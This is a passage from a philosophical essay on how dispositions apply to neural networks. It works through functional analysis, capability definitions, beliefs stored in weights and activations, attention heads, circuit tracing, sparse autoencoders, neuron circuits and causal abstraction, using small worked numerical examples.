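### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

So far we have attributed dispositions to parts. Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) uses them to explain what a whole system can do. It breaks a complex capacity into simpler ones and shows how exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the complex one. For example, an assembly line can build a product because each station can do one small job and the stations work in the right order. A part's function is whichever of its capacities the analysis relies on. This is a causal-role function, as opposed to a selected-effect function, which is the effect for which a selection process preserved the part. Cummins thought an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the complex one and different in kind.

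For example, a network of two neurons can compute the absolute difference between two numbers, x1 and x2. One neuron computes max(0, x1 − x2), the other computes max(0, x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. On (5, 3) the activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 2. The network's capacity to find the difference comes from two simpler capacities, one for when x1 is larger and one for when x2 is larger, and from the addition that combines them.

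Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience*, reply that a functional analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. It leaves out which parts have the simpler capacities and how those parts are connected. Adding these details produces an ordinary mechanistic explanation, so functional analysis is not a separate kind of explanation.

The two-neuron network shows why the missing structure matters. One could also analyze its capacity as finding the larger number, finding the smaller number and subtracting. This analysis gives the right answer for every input, but no component of this network holds the larger or the smaller number. Testing the whole network can't distinguish the two analyses, but looking at the activations on (5, 3) can, because they are 2 and 0 rather than 5 and 3. Piccinini and Craver's objection is therefore strong when the aim is to explain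 how a particular network works. It has less force when the aim is to find what several differently built networks have in common, because the structure that a sketch omits may be what differs between them.

### From whole models to their parts

Machine-learning researchers often attribute dispositions to whole models, usually calling them capabilities. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items, and warns that a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer. Both definitions summarise what a model does on many occasions.

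Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents.

Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In poor light he may fail without having lost the ability. If he lacked the ability, he might still succeed, because he had memorised the labels of these particular vases, or because he sorted vases by their condition and the forgeries happened to be the worn ones. Similarly, a bad prompt can mask a language model's ability, and changing the prompt can then turn failure into success without changing the model. A prompt can also produce a mimic. If it contains an instruction to answer 57 to any question,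 followed by the question 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. For these reasons, Harding and Sharadin reject the view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions.

They also have to decide what counts as part of a model. They identify a language model with the function from tokens to logits, and treat the tokenizer and the procedure for choosing output tokens as background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations. The fink example involves a similar choice. The added neuron belongs to the background if the component is the original neuron alone. If the component is the pair of neurons, it contributes nothing to the output on any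 input, so it has no hidden disposition.

Applying Harding and Sharadin's analysis to a single component, such as a neuron, requires further changes. A neuron does not try to perform a task, and there is no answer key for its activation. The stimulus condition therefore has to refer to the activations the neuron receives, and the manifestation has to be a stated effect, such as the neuron's own activation or a change in the logits. Their analysis leaves room for this because it allows criteria of success to concern a model's internal states as well as its answers. The state of the other components also has to be specified, because it is now part of the background.

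*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) takes a similar step for tasks that depend on other tasks, in models that process images as well as text. It defines three measures of a model's performance on such a task: with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite tasks, and with false answers to them. A model that fails with no help but succeeds when given the correct answers can do the final step and goes wrong earlier.

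A researcher can treat a neuron in the same way by setting the activations that reach it. In the fink example, the original neuron adds nothing on (1, 1) when the network runs normally, but adds 3 when the researcher holds k at 0. Without intervention, k is always 1 on that input, so this test reveals a disposition that no input to the intact network could trigger.

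## Weights, activations and the dispositional–occurrent distinction

A network's weights stay the same whether or not anyone runs it, and its activations exist only during a run. This suggests a simple account in which the weights carry the network's dispositions and the activations are their manifestations. The philosophers David Chalmers and Pierre Beckmann have each proposed a version of this account for beliefs.

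### Attitudes at rest and in use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to describe AI systems partly in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, while dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but can become active. He suggests that a neural network encodes occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional attitudes in its weights. For example, people have a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. When someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgement is occurrent.

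Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. A thermostat has them because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. One can therefore assess his proposal about weights and activations without deciding whether language models really believe anything.

Editing a model's weights provides some evidence for the first half of the proposal. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They traced this answer largely to activations in one middle layer. Researchers can retrain such a layer so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the new weights affect more than the sentence used for the edit. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". If believing that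 the tower is in Rome is a multi-track disposition that should show up in both completions, the edit produced only part of it.

Chalmers does not discuss stimulus conditions or bases, but one can restate his proposal in those terms. The weights are then the basis of a disposition, and are the disposition itself only on Armstrong's view. Activations are both manifestations and stimuli. When the example neuron receives (1, 1), its activation of 1 manifests its own disposition and triggers the dispositions of the neurons that take it as input.

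### Endlessly many beliefs

Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logging" system that would list another system's attitudes over time. He notes that a complete list may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also has the dispositional belief "p or q" for every q, such as "Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese". He suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, logging only the most significant attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion.

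One objection is that the list is endless because the definition ignores how much computation it takes to make a dispositional attitude occurrent. Suppose one model stores p and has general circuitry for evaluating "or", while another stores "p or q" separately. Chalmers's definition attributes the same belief to both. Yet if a researcher edits each model so that it no longer accepts p, then unless the first model accepts q, it will also stop accepting "p or q", while the second will still accept it.

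The example neuron has infinitely many dispositions, one for each pair of inputs, but a short formula covers them all, so their number is not itself a problem. But the definition hides a difference between the models that affects what they would do after an edit. One possible repair is to count only the attitudes that a model can activate within a certain amount of computation. For a transformer, a single pass through its layers is a fairly natural limit. A conclusion that the model reaches only by writing out several intermediate steps would then not count as something it already believed. Even so, both models might evaluate "p or q" in one pass. Distinguishing them requires a description of which components perform the evaluation, which a list of attitudes doesn't include.

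### Reading a matrix by rows and by columns

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) locates dispositional beliefs more precisely. Its starting example is a language model that can write a biography of Michael Jordan from a prompt containing little more than his name. Researchers have traditionally described networks as combining simple features into complex ones, such as edges into shapes. That description fits poorly here, because the prompt contains no biographical details to combine.

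In Beckmann's idealised example, an attention head first copies the feature "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP's input weights detect the two features together and activate a "Michael Jordan" feature. Its output weights then add features such as "plays basketball" to the residual stream. Beckmann calls the detection feature combination and the last step feature recall, in which an active feature triggers the retrieval of stored associations. These associations can be wrong, and some are conceptual rather than facts about the world, such as the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried".

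Both operations are matrix products. The following table shows a made-up set of weights from two input features to three output features:

| Input feature | "Basketball" | "Tennis" | "American" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| "Serena Williams" | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose "Michael Jordan" has an activation of 1 and "Serena Williams" has an activation of 0. One can compute the outputs column by column, so the value for "American", for example, is 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2. Read this way, each column specifies a pattern of inputs to detect. One can also multiply each row by its input's activation and add the rows, which always gives the same result, here 1 × (3, 0, 2) + 0 × (0, 3, 2) = (3, 0, 2). Each row is then a set of stored associations.

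Beckmann maps occurrent beliefs to features encoded in activations, and dispositional beliefs to associations stored in weights. For example, the association between Michael Jordan and basketball is in the weights even while the model processes a recipe. He leaves a careful defence of this mapping to later work.

He also worries that the distinction between recall and combination may not hold, since every matrix product can be read either way. This does not affect the more basic claim that weights are the basis of dispositions, because each entry supports the same conditional on either reading. For example, if "Michael Jordan" has an activation of 1, the layer adds 3 to "basketball". The rows group these conditionals by stimulus, and the columns group them by manifestation. The worry does affect the claim that some of these dispositions are beliefs. If detecting a circle and recalling a fact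 are the same operation, calling only one of them a stored belief needs further justification.

Beckmann says one could accept that the difference lies only in which reading people find more useful. Alternatively, one could look for a measurable difference, and he sketches a "connectivity ratio" for each output feature k:

CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|

Here w_ik is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. A ratio near 1 means one input dominates, which suggests recall, and a ratio near 0 means many inputs contribute, which suggests combination. In the table, "basketball" has a ratio of 3/3 = 1 and "American" has a ratio of 2/4 = 0.5.

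The second figure illustrates a problem with the measure. If the model stored the nationality of 100 Americans with equal weights, the ratio for "American" would fall to 0.01, although each case would be recall just as much as before. A circle detector that combined four equally weighted curves would have a ratio of 0.25, so the measure would rank it as closer to recall than the stored nationalities.

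Beckmann mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the input's activation on a particular run. If only "Michael Jordan" is active, the ratio for "American" is 1, while the circle detector's ratio stays at 0.25 when all four curves are equally active. This fixes the example, but it makes recall a property of a run, whereas a dispositional belief is supposed to exist between runs. One could instead say that the ratio would be high on most inputs that activate "American". That would be a standing property, but it depends on which features tend to occur together, which cannot be read from this layer's weights.

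The ratio also has to apply to weights between features rather than neurons, so researchers must first decompose the network into features. Beckmann proposes two tests, neither yet carried out: checking whether high ratios coincide with recognisable facts, and checking whether the ratios in a trained model fall into two clusters.

### What an attention head would copy

An attention head shows more clearly which parts of a computation are standing and which belong to an occasion. Elhage and colleagues describe its output in three steps. Let x_j be the stream at position j, and let A_ij be the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The vectors that the head averages are its "values", v_j, and its output is h_i:

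v_j = W_V x_j

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

h_i = W_O r_i

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the three steps reduce to one:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

Training fixes the product W_O W_V, called the OV map, which determines what the head adds to the stream for each position it attends to. The shares come from two other matrices, W_Q and W_K. The head computes a "query" q_i = W_Q x_i for the position doing the attending and a "key" k_j = W_K x_j for each position it could attend to. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, exponentiates the results, and divides each by their sum to get the shares.

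In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, x_j is the vector for a word, W_E t_j, where t_j picks out the word. A final matrix W_U turns the stream into logits. The product W_U W_O W_V W_E is therefore a table with an entry for every pair of words. Each entry gives the size of a conditional effect. If the head gives s a share α of its attention, it adds α times the entry for s and t to the logit of t. *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition* describes this half of the head as determining what information moves "once attention is allocated". Attending to s is the stimulus, the change in the logit of t is the manifestation, and the four matrices are the basis.

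Take a vocabulary of three words and a head that tends to copy:

| Word attended to | Change to "cat" | Change to "dog" | Change to "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| "dog" | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| "fish" | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Suppose the prompt is "cat dog" and, at the position of "dog", the head gives 0.9 of its attention to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". The head then changes the logit of "cat" by 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5, that of "dog" by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, and that of "fish" by −0.9 − 0.1 = −1. The table is the same for every prompt, but the attention shares and logit changes are specific to this one.

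The query and key matrices underlie a further disposition, which the shares manifest. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 means that "cat" scored higher than "dog" by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If someone puts "fish" at the start of the prompt and it scores the same as "dog", the shares become 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11, and the logit of "cat" rises by only about 3.1. This doesn't affect the conditional about attending to "cat", but a conditional about prompts that contain "cat" has to account for the other words, because attention is split among them.

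The calculation leaves out biases, layer normalisation, word order, the direct path from a word's own vector to the logits, and any later layers that could respond to what the head adds. In a deeper model, x_j is no longer the vector for a single word, because earlier layers have added to the stream. The OV map still gives the head's response to that vector, but a table of single words no longer covers the vectors the head receives.

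Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each head's table had about 2.5 billion entries. They summarised these tables using eigenvalues. A table has an eigenvalue λ if some combination of words produces λ times the same combination in the logits. Positive eigenvalues therefore suggest copying, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The three-word table has eigenvalues of 5, 5 and 2.

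"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a head with positive eigenvalues as copying only "on average". For example, if attending to the first word in a two-word vocabulary changes the two words' logits by −1 and 2, and attending to the second changes them by −3 and 4, the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both are positive, but attending to the first word lowers that word's own logit. "This head copies" is therefore a generalisation about many conditionals of the form "if the head attends to this word, the word's logit rises", and some of them can be false.

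The tables also revealed errors that follow from the design of the head. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The query and key matrices direct both "in" and "at" back to "keep", but the OV table depends only on the word attended to. Attending to "keep" therefore raises both "mind" and "bay", whichever word comes last, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A researcher can infer this from the matrices without first observing the mistake.

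### One prompt or every prompt

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have described larger models in both ways. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP layers with a second network trained to imitate them, whose units are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph of how active features affected one another and the output. The strength of the link from source feature s to target feature t is

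A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s on that prompt and w_s→t is the weight of the connection. The link therefore combines a conditional with the fact that its stimulus occurred. If the weight is 3 and the activation is 2, the link is 6. If s is inactive on the next prompt, the link disappears. Some connections run through attention heads, and for these w_s→t also depends on the attention shares.

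So that the effects along the links can be summed, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention shares and the scaling in layer normalisation at their values on the prompt, and add back whatever the imitation got wrong. The adjusted model then matches every activation and logit of the original on that prompt, but it can respond differently when someone changes a feature. They compare this to approximating a curve near one point. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew over later layers. This shows that two models can have the same activities on a prompt without having the same dispositions. The team therefore treats its graphs as hypotheses and tests them by intervention.

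Keeping the shares fixed also means that the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they moved it. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by affecting where the heads attended. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes the graphs as only partially revealing the steps behind an output. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add the results to the graphs.

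Ameisen and colleagues also looked for "global weights", which would describe interactions across all prompts. The simplest candidate is the virtual weight, which measures how closely the vectors that feature s adds to the stream line up with the vector that feature t responds to. It does not depend on the input, so it is a natural way to state a disposition. But it covers only direct effects through the stream, because effects through attention heads also depend on the attention shares.

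The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the same stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together on ordinary text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights were to features with no clear connection to games. In such cases the conditional may be true, but it doesn't describe anything the model does with the text it normally receives.

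To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

corrected weight = V_st × E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]

where V_st is the virtual weight and E is an average over a large sample of text. Suppose a target has an activation of 1 on two inputs out of ten and is otherwise inactive. Source A has a virtual weight of 2 and an activation of 1 on those two inputs. Both averages are 0.2, so its corrected weight is 2. Source B has a virtual weight of −5 and is active only on the other eight inputs. Its corrected weight is 0.

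Source B's zero has two possible explanations. Other inputs may already be keeping the target inactive, so that B's weight makes no difference on this sample. Or B itself may be keeping the target inactive, which would produce the zero. Ablating B on the eight inputs would show which is right, since the target would become active only in the second case. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction handles inhibition poorly. They also found that it ranked some connections with tiny virtual weights highly, so it does more than remove interference.

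A virtual weight gives the contribution a source would make directly through the stream at a given activation, while the corrected weight summarises contributions on a sample of text. The corrected weight is more useful for explaining normal behaviour, but less useful for predicting what happens on an unusual prompt that activates two features together for the first time.

Interference was less of a problem when the researchers restricted the inputs to additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could plot a feature's response to every one. Within that range, a full record of what the feature does also shows what it would do. On 36 + 59, the attribution graph showed one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead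 of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same pattern would predict 92. The virtual weights among features active on these problems showed a more general version of the same circuit, and most of its connections were interpretable.

Ameisen and colleagues also worked out something that no single unit could do in one step, whatever its weights. Suppose a unit receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, and becomes active when their sum, f, is positive. Then

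f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because each side contains the same four contributions. If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't respond to exactly the pairs that add up to 5. This explains why the graph contains intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The result is about possible dispositions, and it follows from how units add their inputs.

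### Keys and values that outlast their token

Stored keys and values are the hardest case for the proposal that weights carry dispositions and activations manifest them. A language model generates each new token using the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Later tokens do not change these, so software usually stores them instead of recomputing them. They are activations, since the network computes them from a particular text, but they also determine how the network would process tokens that have not yet arrived.

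Suppose the head with the three-word table has stored the key (2.2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 2.2) for "dog". If a later token produces the query (1, 0), "cat" scores 2.2 and "dog" scores 0. Ignoring the later token's attention to itself, "cat" receives 0.9 of the attention and "dog" receives 0.1, and the logit of "cat" rises by 3.5. If the query is (0, 1) instead, the shares are reversed and the logit of "dog" rises by 3.5. Both conditionals are true before the next token arrives, though that token can produce at most one of the two queries. With a different text, the same weights would have produced different keys, and different conditionals would be true.

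A defender of the proposal could treat the entire text as the stimulus. The stored numbers would then be intermediate steps in a long manifestation, since the weights and the text together determine them. This works as long as nobody intervenes. But a researcher can overwrite the stored value for "cat" with the one for "dog" and change later outputs without altering the text or the weights. The stored value is then part of what causes the response, and it fits Lewis's description of a basis, provided that the disposition belongs to the running network together with its stored keys and values rather than to the weight file alone.

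The fink described earlier works in a similar way within a single pass, because one neuron's activation raises another's threshold. Attention shares can also act like weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records the shares on one run and fixes them on a second, an attention-only model's logits become a linear function of the tokens. The recorded shares are then constants that multiply the inputs.

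Chalmers's two descriptions of an occurrent attitude can also conflict. Suppose a model reads "The key is in the chest" and then a long passage about the weather. While it processes the weather passage, it may not use the information about the key, but it could still use the stored values to answer a question about the key later. The attitude would be occurrent because activations encode the information, but dispositional because the information is inactive and available for later use. The second classification is more useful for predicting the model's answers, because it covers questions that no one has asked yet.

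On that classification, stored values and weights differ mainly in how long they last. Weights also result from earlier inputs, the training examples, but they remain when a conversation ends. If the software then deletes the stored keys and values, the model loses its disposition to answer "in the chest" but would still complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

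## How interpretability research defines its units

To describe a component, researchers must first identify it, whether by what triggers it, what it causes or the operation it performs. This choice affects which descriptions they can later support. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes units native to the network, such as neurons and attention heads, from those that researchers can find only with an added tool, such as a second network trained on the first one's activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers use "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" for different quantities, so two results that sound alike may be about different things.

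### Neurons and polysemanticity

Neurons are the easiest units to find because they are built into the network, but it is harder to say what a neuron represents. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" should have both the right trigger and the right effect. Its activation should be large on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that activation should make the model's output more or less related to blue.

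Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations affects the behaviour associated with each concept. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are often polysemantic too.

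A polysemantic neuron still has a precise disposition. Suppose the inputs to the example neuron, whose activation is max(0, 2x1 + x2 − 2), measure how strongly a text concerns cats (x1) and cars (x2). The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 4) both produce an activation of 2 and add 6 to the output, so this neuron's activation alone doesn't indicate to later layers which topic caused it. The formula describes the neuron's behavior exactly, but the labels "cat neuron" and "car neuron" are both misleading.

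### Features and superposition

Researchers responded by looking for directions in activation space, which can involve many neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activation predicts and causally affects the presence or expression of a concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the structure is a direction φ. The dot product of φ with an activation vector h then measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts are represented this way, but also counterexamples to the claim that all of them are.

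The superposition hypothesis adds that networks encode more features than their activation vectors have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this idea in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A small case shows how it could work. Suppose activation vectors have two dimensions and there are three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

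To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of its direction with h and applies ReLU.

| Features present | h | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, its reading is 1. If two are present, each reading falls to one half, and if all three are present, every reading is 0. Two dimensions are therefore enough for three features only if the features rarely occur together. If the two dimensions are neurons, both are polysemantic, because each helps encode more than one feature. The example also shows that a feature's disposition can be masked, since the conditional "if A is present, its reading is 1" holds when A occurs alone but fails when B is also present.

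Barez and colleagues report that polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so polysemantic neurons are not proof that a network uses superposition.

Unlike Barez and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of a representation as a feature and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Under another definition, a property is a feature if a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to it. This conditional is about a different, larger network, so examining the network at hand can't settle whether it is true. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that satisfactory formal definitions remain elusive.

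Barez and colleagues' definition is the most demanding of these because it requires both prediction and causal influence. Even a direction that meets both requirements may not be the only structure that represents a concept. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may be one of several structures that represent refusal.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

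If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes in an activation vector h from the model and tries to reproduce it using few active units. These units are called latents, partly because "feature" already has so many meanings. Leaving out some bias terms, the autoencoder computes

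z = ReLU(W_in h + b)

ĥ = W_out z

where z contains the activations of the latents and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_out is the direction that one latent contributes. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in h. A standard loss function is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, weighted by λ. Researchers fix the length of the output directions, usually at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_out.

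With the three features above, an autoencoder with one latent per feature reconstructs B exactly at a penalty of λ. An autoencoder whose latents point in the positive and negative directions of the two axes also reconstructs B exactly, but it needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ. When features occur one at a time, the loss is therefore lower for latents that match them.

The same penalty can produce the wrong units. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with a strength of 1. The penalty is 2λ if each feature has its own latent, but about 1.41λ if a single latent points between them with an activation of √2. Training would merge the two features even if they had different effects later in the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe other problems. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces a latent for cats with separate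 latents for breeds of cat. In feature absorption, a latent for words beginning with "e" stays inactive on "elephant" because a latent for that word already represents the information.

The loss contains no term for what the rest of the model does with h, so training selects latents for capturing recurring patterns in the activations, not for their effects. Mueller and colleagues call sparse autoencoders correlational for this reason. According to Joshi and colleagues, a trained autoencoder supports the claim that its latents form a sparse description of the data, but not that they correspond to a unique set of concepts. The latents also depend on the training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats had them. Reconstruction also loses information. When researchers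 inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so each latent has a trigger in the input and an effect on the output. The second network in Ameisen and colleagues' circuit tracing was a cross-layer transcoder, in which one latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

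This brings transcoder latents closer to descriptions of a computation, but a transcoder that matches a layer on the training data may not match it elsewhere. If the layer were the example neuron and the training data were only (1, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 0), a latent with activation max(0, x1) and an output weight of 3 would fit perfectly but give the wrong output for (0, 4). Sharkey and colleagues object more broadly that all of these methods find directions in the activations that go into and come out of the network's mechanisms, whereas the weights and nonlinear functions implement the mechanisms.

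### Circuits

A circuit combines units to explain how a network performs a task. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. They distinguish research that looks for components that together reproduce a capability across a set of prompts from research that traces how the model produced its answer to a single prompt. A circuit from the first kind of research supports a claim about a disposition, though only for prompts like those in the set, while a circuit from the second records activities.

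Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard measures of whether a circuit is any good. Let m(M) be the whole model's average score on the task, m(C) its score when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(M∖C) its score when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) its score when both are. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

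completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is necessary because networks can contain backups. Suppose two copies of the example neuron receive (1, 1) and the network caps its total output at 3. A circuit containing only one copy outputs 3, so its faithfulness is 1. But ablating that copy leaves the network's output at 3, so the circuit's completeness is 1, the worst possible result. A circuit containing both copies has a completeness of 0.

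These measures select circuits by their effects, and the result depends on the type of ablation. Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful ablation shows that the circuit affects the behaviour on the prompts tested, not that the behaviour is located only there.

### The case for returning to neurons

Many researchers stopped using neurons as the nodes of circuits because they expected such circuits to be too large to understand. Arora and colleagues tested this expectation on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They used four sets of sentences, some with a distracting noun before the verb. For each set, they selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 other pairs. The score was the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

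To choose a circuit, they gave every unit an attribution score and kept the units with the highest scores. The score estimates the unit's effect as

change in activation × slope of the task score

where the change is the difference between the two sentences in a pair. If a neuron's activation is 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.4, its score is 0.6. A common method, integrated gradients, estimates the slope by averaging over intermediate activations. Arora and colleagues also used a method called RelP, which calculates the slope after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that are accurate for the sentence in question. They used the approximations only for choosing units, and evaluated every circuit on the original model.

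Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before it applies its output weights, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They think this is because these activations have a privileged basis, meaning that the axes matter to the computation. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), applying ReLU and rotating the result back gives (1, −1) again. The MLP's output vector does not go through such an operation, so its axes have no special role.

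Adding RelP removed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The results held when the researchers selected units without the contrasting sentences. They also traced connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and about 100,000 of these connections gave a faithfulness above 80%.

Next they studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using a version of the model trained to follow instructions. For this question they found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role.

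The result weakens one argument for abandoning neurons, that circuits made of them are too large. It also favours neurons on accuracy, because they are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. When Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders, they let the autoencoders' errors count as extra units in the circuit.

But the neurons may still be polysemantic. A neuron that helps with verb agreement could also respond to something unrelated that never appears in these sentences. The evaluation also used mean ablation, which preserves whatever the neurons outside the circuit contribute equally to every sentence, so the 200 neurons are the ones that distinguish singular from plural, not all the neurons the model needs to produce a verb. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and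 that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. The choice between neurons and learned features now depends less on the number of units in a circuit than on how well people can describe each one.

### Variables in a causal abstraction

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that carry it out. Mueller and colleagues describe a causal abstraction as a simpler causal graph that keeps only the most important steps, ideally ones that people can interpret. Each step is a variable, which researchers try to match to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a subspace.

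Researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, to test whether part of a network matches part of an algorithm. They run the network on a base input but replace the part's activation with the one it had on a source input. They then make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm to predict the result, and check whether the network gives the same result.

The two-neuron network that computes the difference between two numbers has activations p = max(0, x1 − x2) and q = max(0, x2 − x1). One algorithm for this task adds p and q, and a second subtracts the smaller number from the larger. With (5, 3) as the base input and (7, 1) as the source, p and q are 2 and 0 on the base and 6 and 0 on the source. Replacing p with its source value changes the output to 6, as the first algorithm predicts. Under the second algorithm, replacing the larger number, 5, with the source's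 larger number, 7, should give 7 − 3 = 4.

No combination of the two neurons can encode "the larger number" in the way the second algorithm requires. The sources (10, 4) and (7, 1) produce the same activations, 6 and 0, so replacing any part of the network's activations with values from either source must have the same effect. The second algorithm, however, predicts 4 for one source and 7 for the other.

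Causal abstraction defines a variable by the operation it performs in an algorithm. The variable's trigger and effect matter only insofar as they fit that operation. The claim that a part of the network plays this role is also dispositional, since it concerns what the output would be under every possible replacement, including some that ordinary inputs never produce. With (5, 3) as the base and (1, 7) as the source, replacing q gives activations of 2 and 6, although no input to this network makes both neurons active. The output is 8, as the first algorithm predicts. Whether success on such cases should count in the algorithm's favour depends on whether the goal is to explain the network's normal behaviour or all of its dispositions.

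### Components made of weights

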